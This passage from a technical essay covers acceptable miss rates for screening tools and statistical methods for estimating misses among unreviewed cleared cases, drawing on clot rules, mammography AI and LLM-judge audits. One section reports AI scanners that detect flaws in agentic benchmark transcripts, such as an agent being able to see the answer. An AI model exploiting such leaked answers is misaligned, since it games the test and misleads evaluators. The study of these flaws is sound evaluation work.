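Parity therefore has to be judged in the same kind of patient. If the 1.2% came from a population in which 20% had a clot, the same scan would leave a risk of only about 0.4% among self-referred emergency patients, of whom 7% have one (own arithmetic, using the odds form of Bayes' theorem). The PERC rule's failure rate in those patients is 1.12%, about three times as high, so PERC would fail a strict parity test. It may still be the better choice because it spares patients the radiation and expense of a scan, but that again justifies it by the burdens of testing rather than by parity.

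A miss may also be defined differently for the scan and the rule, which may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. After a normal scan, researchers usually count clots found during follow-up, including some that formed after the scan. When they test a rule on old records, many of the patients it would have cleared had actually been scanned, so small clots that might never have caused trouble count as misses. Geersing and colleagues suspect that this inflated the failure rates of some newer rules.

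A third difficulty is deciding which expert to match. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* includes a study by Runyon and colleagues (2005) of 2,477 emergency patients, 6% of whom had a clot in the lung. Doctors using their judgement missed 31% of the clots, and 2.6% of the patients they considered low-risk had one. The Wells rule did slightly worse, missing 38% of the clots, and 3.0% of the patients it classed as low-risk had one. Comparing a screen with a doctor's judgement therefore gives a limit about twice as high as comparing it with a scan.

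Experts sometimes set a higher standard than the tool can reach. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* examined a points system that rates patients with chest pain on their history, heart trace, age, risk factors and troponin. A major cardiac event occurred in 2.2% of the patients whom doctors discharged under usual care and in 5.2% of those with a low HEART score. The benchmark depended heavily on what counted as an event, and the rate under usual care fell to 0.5% when only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures were included.

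### Limits that rise with prevalence

A fixed limit becomes easier to meet when doctors start testing people who are less likely to be ill, as has happened with deep vein thrombosis (clots in the leg veins). Dronkers, Ende-Verhaar and colleagues (2017), in *Disease prevalence dependent failure rate in diagnostic management studies*, found that prevalence among tested patients had fallen by about 2.65 percentage points every five years. They attributed the fall to greater awareness of the disease and to ultrasound, which is easier on patients than the older X-ray test. Writing for a committee of the International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis, they proposed a limit that varies with prevalence.

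They pooled 46 studies with 28,145 patients, in which prevalence ranged from 5.7% to 47% and the average failure rate was 0.80%. They then fitted a straight line to the results, with both quantities in percent:

failure rate = 0.28 + 0.026 × prevalence

For the limit, they took the upper 95% confidence bound of that line:

limit = 1.25 + 0.026 × prevalence

The limit is 1.5% at a prevalence of 10% and 1.8% at a prevalence of 20%. The 1.8% limit is more than twice the average failure rate in the pooled studies, whose mean prevalence was also 20%. The line is a rough guide because prevalence explained only about a fifth of the variation between studies.

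The formula is based on what earlier studies achieved, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. It does not account for the harm of a missed clot or the cost of an ultrasound scan. Dronkers and colleagues intend it only for planning studies, so that researchers recruit enough patients, and state that doctors should not use it in practice.

The society has similar limits for clots in the lung, also for planning only. Geersing and colleagues applied them to four settings as an illustration. Several of the strategies they compared use a blood test for D-dimer, fragments left by a dissolving clot, and differ in how high a level they allow.

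| Setting | Mean prevalence | Limit on the failure rate | Strategy that clears most patients within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referred emergency patients | 7% | 0.71–1.86% | PERC |
| Primary care | 9% | 0.72–1.87% | D-dimer cut-off adjusted to clinical probability |
| Referred patients | 20% | 0.78–1.93% | D-dimer cut-off adjusted to age |
| Hospital and nursing home patients | 24% | 0.80–1.95% | None |

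Between the first setting and the last, the odds of a clot before any test rise about fourfold, but the upper end of the limit rises by only a twentieth (own arithmetic). A rule must therefore be much better at excluding clots in hospital patients than in the emergency department, and none of the rules was good enough. The scan's 6.3% failure rate in high-probability patients suggests that scanning everyone might not meet the limit in hospital patients either.

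### How the DAYS score failed

The DAYS score is a rule for leg clots based on two items, whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis and whether the calf is swollen by 3 cm or more. If neither applies, the rule doubles the D-dimer level at which a patient needs an ultrasound scan. In *External validation of the DAYS score for suspected deep vein thrombosis*, Halstensen, Hardeland and colleagues (2025) applied it to the records of 1,312 Norwegian patients, 20% of whom had a clot. They also tested the Wells rule for leg clots, the usual standard, and a score of their own that they had developed on the same patients.

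| Rule | Patients cleared | Clots missed | Failure rate | Upper 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAYS | 455 | 11 | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| New score | 519 | 7 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Wells | 271 | 2 | 0.7% (own arithmetic) | 2.6% (own arithmetic) |

Halstensen and colleagues decided in advance that the upper confidence limit for the failure rate must not exceed 2%. DAYS and their own score both failed this test. The Wells rule also failed, though they do not mention it. It missed only two clots among the 271 patients it cleared, but that is too few patients to rule out a failure rate above 2%. With twice as many patients and the same miss rate, it would have passed.

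Other published limits would have led to different verdicts. At 20% prevalence, the thrombosis society's formula gives a limit of 1.8%. Only DAYS fails if we compare the failure rate itself with that limit, as Geersing and colleagues did for lung clots. All three rules pass under an older convention, which allows the upper confidence limit to reach 4.4%. Halstensen and colleagues took the stricter 2% limit from the original DAYS study and could find no literature to justify applying it to the upper confidence limit.

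The 4.4% limit also has a weak basis. Dronkers and colleagues trace it to a study of 160 patients with a normal venogram, the older X-ray test, two of whom (1.3%) later had a clot. If the study had been ten times as large and found the same rate, its upper confidence limit would have been about 1.9% (own arithmetic). Researchers could use a lenient limit for decades largely because the study was small.

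Seven of the 11 clots that DAYS missed were in the lower leg, where doctors disagree about whether treatment is necessary. Without those seven, the failure rate falls to 0.9%, although the upper confidence limit stays above 2%. People who agree on an acceptable failure rate can still disagree about which misses to count.

### What clinicians say they accept

Another way to find a limit is to ask the people who make the decisions. Than and colleagues (2013), in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, surveyed 1,029 emergency physicians in several countries about chest pain, and 82% would accept a missed cardiac event in at most 1% of the patients they sent home.

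Later surveys found even lower tolerance. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues put the same question to people attending an emergency medicine conference in 2018 (*Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, 2021). Of 509 respondents, 47% would accept a miss rate of only 0.01% to 0.1%, and 29% would accept 1% to 2%. Later in 2018, the American College of Emergency Physicians published its policy, which treats a missed diagnosis rate of 1% to 2% as acceptable. Samuels and colleagues repeated the survey at the 2021 conference and got almost the same results. Half would accept only 0.01% to 0.1%, and 31% would accept 1% to 2%.

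Both conference surveys had weak samples. The 2018 respondents were about a third of the 1,391 people attending, and they may have been more conscientious, or more anxious, than their colleagues. In 2021, only 126 of the 2,187 people who watched online responded, and the number who saw the survey is unknown. With so few responses, the surveys could have missed a real shift of nine percentage points towards the guideline (own arithmetic). They are better evidence that many clinicians want a very low limit than that the guideline had no effect.

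Clinicians also want a limit that their tools cannot meet. Samuels and colleagues report that patients with a low HEART score have a risk of 0.8% to 1.7%, or 0.4% when two troponin tests are added. A doctor who insisted on 0.1% could not use these scores to discharge anyone. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* reports that Dutch general practitioners aim to miss 0.1% to 1.0% of acute coronary syndromes, while earlier studies of their practices found miss rates of 0.7% to 2% in normal hours. One Dutch study of 298 patients, which included out-of-hours clinics, found 8.2%.

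Respondents to these surveys choose a limit without being told what it would cost to meet. Under the ratio C ÷ L (the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss), accepting a limit of 2% implies that a miss is 50 times as costly as a review, and accepting 0.01% implies that it is 10,000 times as costly. Some respondents may hold that last view after reflection, but others probably chose the smallest number that seemed responsible.

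Confusion about denominators could also push the answers down. Doctors often hear that emergency departments miss 2% of heart attacks. Weinstock and colleagues point out that the study behind this figure found 19 missed heart attacks among 10,689 patients, or fewer than two in 1,000. The two figures are compatible because 2% is about the share of *heart attacks* missed, while the smaller figure is a share of all the patients studied. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* gives the share of heart attacks missed as 2.1% in the United States and 4.6% in Canada. A doctor who is thinking of fewer than two in 1,000 will find a limit of 1% to 2% of discharged patients alarmingly high.

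Fear of being sued is the usual explanation for low tolerance, and some direct evidence supports it. Brooker, Hastings and colleagues (2015), in *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates*, questioned emergency physicians as they admitted patients with a possible acute coronary syndrome. In 30% of 259 cases, the physician said they would not have admitted the patient without the legal risk, and in 29% they would have sent the patient home if a miss rate of 1% to 2% had been accepted.

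The similarity of those two figures suggests that an official limit could reassure doctors about as much as complete legal immunity. Both answers are hypothetical, though, and in about 70% of cases the physician would have admitted the patient anyway. The conference surveys did not measure fear of litigation. The share of respondents from the United States fell from 78% in 2018 to about half in 2021, yet the answers barely changed. If American malpractice law were the main reason for the low limits, the second group should have accepted higher ones, although with 126 respondents this is weak evidence.

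A survey can show whether clinicians will follow a limit. It cannot show whether the limit is right, and it leaves out the patients.

### Limits fixed before a trial

Trials of a new method often use a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance that the researchers will tolerate in exchange for other benefits. They set the margin before the trial and then calculate a confidence interval for the difference in performance between the new method and the old. If the interval excludes losses as large as the margin, they call the new method non-inferior, though it may still be somewhat worse.

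Researchers can set a generous margin. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* describes a trial in Asia of a faster way to rule out heart attacks. Its designers expected 3% of patients sent home under usual care to have a cardiac event within 30 days, and they set the margin at 1.5 percentage points, citing clinical judgement and the available literature. The new procedure could therefore pass with an event rate well above 3% if the upper confidence limit stayed below 4.5%.

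The randomised MASAI trial in Sweden, mentioned earlier, tested AI in breast screening with a tighter margin. The software scored each mammogram, and most examinations then went to one radiologist instead of two. The researchers had decided that the interval cancer rate with AI support could be at most 20% higher than the rate with double reading. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, so the limit would be 2.11 per 1,000.

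The observed rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but these cancers are rare enough that the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, calculated from the published rates, runs from about 0.65 to 1.18 (own arithmetic), so its upper end is just inside the margin of 1.20. The results are compatible with AI support reducing interval cancers by about a third or increasing them by 18%. The trial also supports replacing only the second reader, because at least one radiologist still read every examination.

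A regulator can instead judge a device against a fixed performance goal. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. The evidence came from a trial in primary care clinics, reported by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They had set goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and they compared the system's results with a specialist reading centre's grading of more detailed images.

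The system's sensitivity was 87.2%, so it missed about one true case in eight, and its specificity was 90.7%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the estimate met the goal but the lower end of the interval did not. The system would have failed the kind of test that Halstensen and colleagues applied to DAYS, which requires the unfavourable end of the interval to meet the limit.

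The false negative rate of up to 15% for diabetic eye disease cannot be compared directly with the 2% limit for blood clots, because the first is a share of people who have the disease and the second is a share of people who test negative. If 10% of the people screened had the eye disease, a system with IDx-DR's accuracy would miss it in about 1.5% of those who tested negative (own arithmetic). The consequences of a miss also differ. Diabetic eye disease usually develops over years, so a later screening may find a case that an earlier one missed, whereas a clot in the lung can kill within days.

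### Limits in a supply contract

Manufacturers faced the same problem long before software screened patients. A buyer of 10,000 bolts cannot test them all, so buyer and seller agree on a sampling plan. The buyer tests a fixed number and accepts the batch if no more than an agreed number are faulty. This is called acceptance sampling, and the international standard ISO 2859-1 contains tables of such plans.

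The contract usually specifies an acceptable quality level, which is the average share of faulty items that the buyer will routinely tolerate. A common plan for a level of 1% is to test 125 items and accept the batch if three or fewer are faulty. The chance of acceptance depends on the true share of faulty items in the batch.

| Faulty items in the batch | Chance that the buyer accepts it |
|---|---|
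| 1% | 96% |
| 2% | 76% |
| 5.3% | 10% |

Under this plan, a batch with 2% faulty items usually passes, so the acceptable quality level of 1% is not a maximum. The level mainly protects the seller, because the plan rarely rejects good batches. The buyer's protection is measured separately by the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a batch so bad that the buyer would want to refuse it. That risk is 10% for batches with 5.3% faulty items.

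An expert could apply the same plan to a screen by treating the cleared cases as the batch and testing 125 of them. A contract would then have to state a miss rate at which the screen should nearly always pass and a higher one at which it should nearly always fail. Most of the medical limits above are single numbers, so researchers are left to argue afterwards about whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the end of its confidence interval. Contracts also help when the buyer suffers from the faults, because the buyer then has a reason to insist on a strict limit.

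### Equal totals, different cases

Parity compares the total number of missed cases, but an expert and a screen with equal totals can miss different people. Suppose each misses 100 of 1,000 true cases. If their errors are independent, they have only about ten missed cases in common. Replacing the expert with the screen then harms about 90 people whose condition the expert would have found, and helps about 90 others whom the expert would have missed.

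This exchange is neutral for someone who cares only about the number of people harmed, but not if the screen's misses are more serious. An expert may overlook mostly small and doubtful cases, while a screen occasionally clears an obvious and dangerous one. The reverse is also possible, as with the DAYS score, whose misses were mostly clots in the lower leg. Before relying on parity, an organisation should therefore compare the severity of both sets of misses, which requires experts to review at least some of the cases the screen cleared.

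The same fact also weakens the case for replacement, because using the screen and the expert together would leave only the ten misses they share. The saving from dropping the expert has to be worth the other 90 misses, which the expert would have caught. Comparing the screen only with the expert working alone leaves out this loss.

### Small losses in succession

A screen that passes a non-inferiority trial may become the standard for the next trial. If each new method is slightly worse than the last, every method can pass its trial while the total loss grows. Suppose that five successive methods of breast screening each had 10% more interval cancers than the one before, well within a 20% margin. The rate would rise from 1.76 to 2.8 per 1,000 women, an increase of 61% (own arithmetic), which would far exceed the margin if it came from a single change.

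A limit based on past results could rise each time it is updated. The thrombosis society's formula allows a failure rate of 1.8% at 20% prevalence, although the studies behind it averaged 0.80%. If doctors adopted several rules with failure rates near 1.7% and a later committee fitted a new line to studies of those rules, the next limit would be higher. This has not happened in mammography, where the MASAI estimate favoured the new method.

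The simplest protection is to keep one old benchmark and measure every new method against it, but this becomes difficult once the old method goes out of use, as venography largely has. A limit based on the consequences of a miss avoids this problem because it does not depend on how well the previous method performed.

### Subgroups with a higher miss rate

Parity can conceal a group of high-risk patients, just as a low average can, and rules for blood clots provide several examples. In *Safety and Efficiency of Diagnostic Strategies for Ruling Out Pulmonary Embolism*, Stals, Takada and colleagues (2022) pooled the records of 20,553 patients and looked separately at men and women, age groups, people with cancer and people with an earlier clot. With the newer, adjustable D-dimer cut-offs, predicted failure rates in these subgroups were between 2% and 4%, compared with a traditional limit of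 2% to 3%.

Stals and colleagues nevertheless judged the strategies acceptably safe overall, because differences in how the studies confirmed a clot probably inflated the failure rates of the newer cut-offs. The newer cut-offs also reduced the share of patients who needed a scan, from about 70% with a fixed cut-off to between 40% and 50%. The reduction was smaller for patients aged 80 or over and for those with cancer than for young patients.

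The most informative subgroup is often the patients whom a new rule clears but the old rule would have sent for a scan. *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* tested a new rule on 748 patients in primary care. It cleared 603 of them and missed three clots, a failure rate of 0.50%. All three were among the 134 cleared patients whose D-dimer was above the traditional cut-off but below the new, higher one. The failure rate in that group was 2.24%, and the other 469 cleared patients had no clots.

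The pattern is stronger in the DAYS data. Eight of the 11 misses were among the 66 patients whom the rule cleared only because it had doubled the D-dimer cut-off. The failure rate was 12% in that group and 0.8% in the other 389 cleared patients (own arithmetic). Most of the misses therefore come from one change that the rule's designers could reverse, although the overall rate of 2.4% makes the rule as a whole look slightly too lenient.

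Checking every subgroup against the limit would be safer, but few studies are large enough. In the YEARS study, the 95% confidence interval for those 134 patients ran from 0.58% to 6.90%. Even with no missed clots, 134 patients would have been too few to show that the failure rate was below 2%.

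## Estimating missed cases when cleared cases are not reviewed

Every limit discussed so far assumes that the screen's miss rate is known, but the records of a working screen do not contain it. In the running example of 10,000 cases, experts review the 1,170 flagged cases and find that 190 have the condition, but they never see the ten misses among the 8,830 cleared cases. Sensitivity calculated from the experts' records is therefore 190 out of 190, or 100%, when the true figure is 95%. Specificity calculated from the same records is 0%, because every case without the condition that the experts reviewed was a false alarm.

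This is an extreme form of verification bias. The bias is harder to notice when experts review a few of the cleared cases. Suppose they review a random tenth of them, 883 cases, and find one miss. Their records then contain 191 true cases, of which the screen flagged 190, so its sensitivity appears to be 99.5%. They also contain 1,862 non-cases, of which the screen cleared 882, so its specificity appears to be 47% instead of 90%.

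### The Begg-Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It estimates how common the condition is among flagged cases and among cleared cases separately, and then applies each estimate to the whole group. Let F be the number of flagged cases and C the number of cleared cases. Let a be the share of reviewed flagged cases that have the condition, and f the share of reviewed cleared cases that have it. Then

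sensitivity = F × a ÷ (F × a + C × f)

In the example, F × a is 190. The experts found one miss in 883 reviews, so C × f is 8,830 ÷ 883, or 10. The corrected sensitivity is 190 ÷ (190 + 10), or 95%. The same weighting restores the specificity to 90%.

The correction assumes that, within both the cleared and the flagged group, selection for review is unrelated to whether the patient has the condition. Random selection guarantees this, but a doctor's judgement does not. If doctors send 883 cleared patients for review because they look ill, and these include five of the ten misses, the correction multiplies five by ten to estimate 50 misses, which gives a sensitivity of 79%. Statisticians can adjust for the reason patients were selected only if it was recorded. If the reason was age, for example, they can apply the correction within each age group and combine the results.

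Even with random selection, the corrected sensitivity can vary a lot by chance when misses are rare. A random tenth of the cleared cases has a 35% chance of containing none of the ten misses, in which case the corrected sensitivity is 100%. If it contains three, the corrected sensitivity is 86%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that verdicts on flagged cases alone cannot set any useful upper limit on misses. Their proof compares a situation in which no cleared case has the condition with one in which every cleared case does. The experts' records of flagged cases are identical in both, so a method that has to be right in either situation can never rule out the second. Without reviewing cleared cases, an analyst can set a useful limit only by assuming something about them, for example that the risk keeps falling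 as the screen's score falls. That assumption may be reasonable, but the flagged cases cannot confirm it.

### Auditing a random sample of cleared cases

The most direct remedy is to have experts review a random sample of the cleared cases. If the false omission rate is f, the chance that they find no misses in n cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. When they find none, the 95% upper bound on the false omission rate is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3 ÷ n, the rule of thumb used earlier, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the false omission rate is below 0.2%, the limit in the earlier cost example, experts need to review about 1,500 cases without finding a miss.

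The screen in the example has a false omission rate of 0.11%, below the 0.2% limit, but it would pass this audit only about 18% of the time. The 1,500 reviews would include 1.7 misses on average, and one miss is enough to fail. A good screen is more likely to pass a larger audit that allows some misses. Each row of this table describes an audit that a screen at the 0.2% limit would pass only 5% of the time.

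| Misses allowed | Reviews needed | Chance that a screen at 0.11% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 18% |
| 5 | 5,300 | 45% |
| 10 | 8,500 | 63% |
| 18 | 13,300 | 81% |

The last audit is larger than the group of 8,830 cleared cases, so it makes sense only for a screen that will keep clearing cases for a long time. At $2,000 a review, it would cost about $26.7 million. It would find about 15 misses, which at $1 million each would repay more than half of that cost. The remaining $11.6 million equals the screen's gain from about one and a half batches of 10,000 cases.

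Proving that a screen meets its limit therefore costs much less when the screen is far better than the limit requires. A screen with a false omission rate of 0.02% would pass the audit of 1,500 cases 74% of the time. If a screen is only slightly better than its limit, an organisation may spend less by improving it than by proving that it meets the limit.

The rule of three also needs independent cases, or a sample drawn at random from all the cleared ones. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026), a small single-author study, tested AI code review on eight pieces of code, three times each. In one arrangement, the AI system made 178 claims about the code and none was judged wrong. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.7% for the error rate. Kwon prints 2.1%, which matches the upper end of a two-sided interval, but declines to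 treat it as a bound because claims about the same piece of code tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between such claims were a modest 0.1, the 178 would carry about as much information as 57 independent ones, and the bound would be about 5% (own arithmetic). An evaluator who audits 1,500 AI responses from 20 conversations has the same problem. Drawing the 1,500 at random from all cleared responses avoids it, at least for conclusions about those responses.

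### The fewest reviews that can certify a limit

A cleverer audit might get by with fewer reviews, for example by choosing each case in the light of what the previous ones revealed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculated how much this could help. They consider a pool of N cleared cases and an audit that must rule out m or more misses. The audit may wrongly certify a bad pool with probability at most δ, and it may fail to certify a pool with no misses with probability at most β. They prove that when the pool has no misses, any such audit needs on average at least

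(1 − β − δ) × N ÷ m

reviews of cleared cases.

The argument compares a pool of N cases that has no misses with the same pool after m cases, chosen at random, are turned into misses. An audit that reviews T cases has a chance of at most m × T ÷ N of including any of these misses. If it includes none, its results are the same as for the clean pool, so it is just as likely to certify the pool with misses. To keep such mistakes rare, T has to be of the order of N ÷ m.

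In the running example, a limit of 0.2% on 8,830 cleared cases means ruling out 18 or more misses. With δ at 5% and β at 20%, any audit needs at least about 370 reviews on average. A simple random sample that finds no misses needs about 1,350, slightly fewer than the rule of three suggests because the pool is finite (own arithmetic). Even the best possible method could therefore reduce the number of reviews by a factor of less than four. The theorem applies to audits that must be valid wherever the misses are. An auditor who assumes that misses cluster near the cut-off can review fewer cases, but the resulting certificate is valid only if that assumption holds.

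The result also shows why verifying a cap on the number of misses takes so much expert review. The ratio N ÷ m stays the same as the pool grows if the limit is a rate, but if the limit is a fixed number, such as at most five misses a year, the required sample grows in proportion to the pool. To verify that five-miss limit, experts would have to review 39% of the cleared cases and find no misses, whether there were 10,000 cleared cases or ten million (own arithmetic).

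### Few wrong clearances, many missed cases

An audit of cleared cases directly measures the false omission rate, but it may give very little information about sensitivity, which people often also want to know. This happened in Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TensorBound*, with a language model that screened reports of software faults.

Li and colleagues searched 7,509 public reports for one kind of fault in the software that prepares AI models to run on particular hardware. Language models excluded 6,729 reports and passed on 780, of which people confirmed 264. To check the exclusions, two people reviewed a random sample of 600 excluded reports without seeing the models' decisions, and found four misses. With 95% confidence, at least 98.53% of the excluded reports were rightly excluded, well above the 95% target that Li and colleagues had set.

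Four misses in 600 reviewed exclusions imply about 45 among all 6,729, with a 95% interval of 14 to 111. The estimated sensitivity, which Li and colleagues call recall, is therefore 264 ÷ (264 + 45), or 85.5%, with an interval of 70.4% to 95.0%. The screen may therefore have missed between 5% and about 30% of true reports.

The 95% target was also very easy to meet. By these estimates, only about 4% of the reports described the fault, so a screen that excluded every report without reading it would have been right about 96% of the time (own arithmetic). Passing the test is therefore weak evidence on its own that the screen works, and Li and colleagues were right to estimate sensitivity as well.

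The sample had three parts of 200 reports each, which contained zero, three and one misses respectively. The estimated sensitivity would have been 100% from the first part alone and 72% from the second alone (own calculation). The estimates differ so much because each miss in a sample of 200 represents 34 in the full set.

### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

A sensitivity estimate is more precise when the audit contains more true cases, but true cases are scarce. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* with AI scanners that read transcripts, the step-by-step records of AI agents working on test tasks. The scanners looked for four flaws that make a test result meaningless, such as an answer left where the agent could read it.

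Mohl and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 verified true cases to get a usable estimate of sensitivity. If 10% of transcripts had a flaw, they would need a random sample of about 1,000 transcripts. The running example, where prevalence is 2%, would require 5,000 cases. To save work, they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 cleared transcripts from each benchmark. They weighted each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represented, as the Begg-Greenes correction does. They still had trouble reaching 100 true cases, and the intervals for sensitivity were wide.

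| Flaw sought by the GPT-5.4 scanner | Transcripts reviewed | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | 333 | 70% (58–84%) | 84% (82–86%) |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 25% (13–51%) | 97% (96–98%) |
| Answer could be guessed | 79 | 93% (80–100%) | 86% (80–92%) |
| Broken tools | 167 | 74% (42–100%) | 89% (88–90%) |

The specificity intervals are much narrower because there were many transcripts without a flaw. The scanner might find every case of broken tools or fewer than half of them. Its overall accuracy would look similar either way because few transcripts had that flaw.

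The people who graded these transcripts could see the scanners' output. That probably helped them find flaws they would otherwise have missed, but it may have made them more likely to agree with the scanners, which would make the scanners look more accurate than they are.

### Dividing reviews between flagged and cleared cases

An equal split between flagged and cleared cases is easy to organise but seldom the best way to estimate sensitivity. Sensitivity depends on the ratio of true cases found to true cases missed, so its relative error combines the errors in both counts. With n₁ reviews of flagged cases and n₀ of cleared cases, the variance of the logarithm of that ratio is approximately

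(1 − a) ÷ (n₁ × a) + (1 − f) ÷ (n₀ × f)

where a and f are the shares of true cases in the two groups, as before. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when each group gets reviews in proportion to the square root of (1 − a) ÷ a or (1 − f) ÷ f. In the running example a is 16.2% and f is 0.11%, so the cleared cases should get about 13 reviews for every one that the flagged cases get.

Experts usually review all flagged cases anyway, so the whole audit budget can go to cleared cases. If the screen produces a score, it can help in choosing which of them to review. Suppose that the 883 cleared cases closest to the cut-off contain eight of the ten misses and the other 7,947 contain two. A simple random audit of 1,500 cleared cases would estimate the number of misses with a standard error of 7.0. If experts instead review 600 of the cases near the cut-off and 900 of the rest, the standard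 error falls to 4.4. A simple random audit would need about 3,000 reviews to match that.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, designed an audit of this type for 35,618 job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not remote. The postings were divided into ten groups by how likely the model was to label them remote, and readers checked some flagged and some unflagged postings in each group. The usual check, which covers only flagged postings, would have found the label very accurate, but the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs. In the group where remote work was rarest, it missed 73% of the remote jobs, although only 1.2% of the unflagged postings there were remote.

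The missed jobs also paid about 8% more than the ones the model caught, because the model tended to miss a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and long postings were more often for well-paid jobs. When the pay gap between remote and other jobs was estimated from the model's labels, the result was nearly 40% too low. Farahat attributes about two thirds of that error to which jobs the model missed and the rest to how many it missed.

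In a stratified audit, it is risky to review so few of the apparently safe cases, the largest group, that each review has a large weight in the estimate. In Farahat's audit, one reading in that group could stand for 300 postings, so a single misjudged posting could change the estimate considerably.

### Correcting the output of an imperfect judge

When nobody reviews the new cases but the screen's sensitivity and specificity are known from earlier work, an analyst can use those two rates and the share of cases the screen flags to estimate how common the condition is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978, and evaluators of AI systems can apply it to an LLM judge.

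Let q be the share of cases flagged and p the prevalence. The flagged cases consist of true cases that the screen catches and non-cases that it wrongly flags, so

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the running example, q is 11.7%, and the formula gives (0.117 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85, or 2%, the true prevalence. The expected misses are p × (1 − Se), or 0.1% of cases screened.

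Suppose the analyst believes the specificity is 0.88 instead of 0.90. The formula then gives −0.003 ÷ 0.83, or about −0.4%, which is impossible. If the analyst believes the specificity is 0.92, the estimate is 4.3%, about twice the estimate at 0.90. Most flagged cases are false alarms when the condition is rare, so a small error in the expected number of false alarms can be as large as the number of true cases. Sensitivity affects the prevalence estimate much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.80 instead of 0.95 raises the prevalence estimate only to 2.4%, but it makes the estimated number of misses almost five times as high.

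Estimating a specificity of 90% to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 reviewed non-cases. Even then, a prevalence estimate of 2% would be uncertain by about 1.2 points in either direction (own arithmetic). Some analysts replace negative prevalence estimates with zero, which can falsely suggest that the condition is absent.

The correction works much better when the condition is common. Said and Sani's judge labelled 64.8% of responses unsafe. The reconstructed table in the first section gives the judge a sensitivity of 86.5% and a specificity of 87.0%, so the corrected share of unsafe responses is 70.5%. Lowering the specificity by two percentage points reduces the corrected share only to 69.6% (own arithmetic).

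The Rogan-Gladen correction also requires the error rates to be the same in the new cases as in the old ones. Prediction-powered estimators, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid this requirement by having experts review a random sample of the new cases. The simplest version is

estimate = share that the judge flags among all cases + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample

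Each verdict counts as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. In Said and Sani's 270 reviewed responses, the judge missed 26 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones, so the experts' average verdict is 16 ÷ 270, or 5.9 points, higher than the judge's. The estimated unsafe share is 70.7%, with a margin of about 4.3 points if the 270 were a random sample. The experts' verdicts alone would give 71.5% with a margin of 5.4 points. Adding the judge's labels therefore narrows the margin about as much as 150 more expert reviews would (own arithmetic).

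When the condition is rare, the simple version can be less precise than expert verdicts alone. Suppose that experts review a random 1,500 of the 10,000 cases in the running example. Their verdicts alone give a prevalence of 2% with a margin of about 0.7 points. The prediction-powered estimate has a margin of about 1.5 points, because the false alarms add more noise than the screen's correct flags remove. Later versions weight the screen's verdicts to minimise the error, but in this example that narrows the margin only slightly. Reviewing every flagged case, and 1,500 cleared ones as well, is far better. False alarms then cause no uncertainty, and the margin falls to roughly 0.14 points.

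Farahat uses the prediction-powered approach within each group of postings. The approach directly compares the reader's verdict with the model's and doesn't assume that errors occur at random, so it still works when the model tends to miss the better-paid jobs.

### Waiting for missed cases to appear

When cleared cases can't be reviewed, or when a review would harm patients, the usual substitute is follow-up, such as counting interval cancers in breast screening. Follow-up can cover every cleared case, whereas an audit covers only a sample, and it costs little if hospitals already keep the records.

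Follow-up counts only misses that cause noticeable trouble within the chosen period. If six of the ten misses in the running example are found in that time, the apparent sensitivity is 190 ÷ 196, or 97%. A longer period reveals more misses but, as with interval cancers, also adds more illness that began after the screen. These two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Patients who move away or die of another cause also drop out of the count unless someone traces them.

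The small, harmless clots that complicated the comparison of rules with scans also make the screen's sensitivity look higher than it is. Scans find these clots in flagged patients, where they count as true cases, but nobody learns of them in cleared patients. An audit avoids this bias by giving both groups the same review. If an audit and follow-up cover the same cleared cases, the audit can also show what share of misses the follow-up detects, although it would have to find a few dozen misses to estimate that share with any precision.

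Faults in software can be harder to follow up than illnesses. A harmful answer from a language model may hurt someone who never reports it, or whose complaint nobody connects with the answer. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence that a screen misses few cases than a low number of clots in patients doctors have actively followed.

### Errors in the expert's verdict

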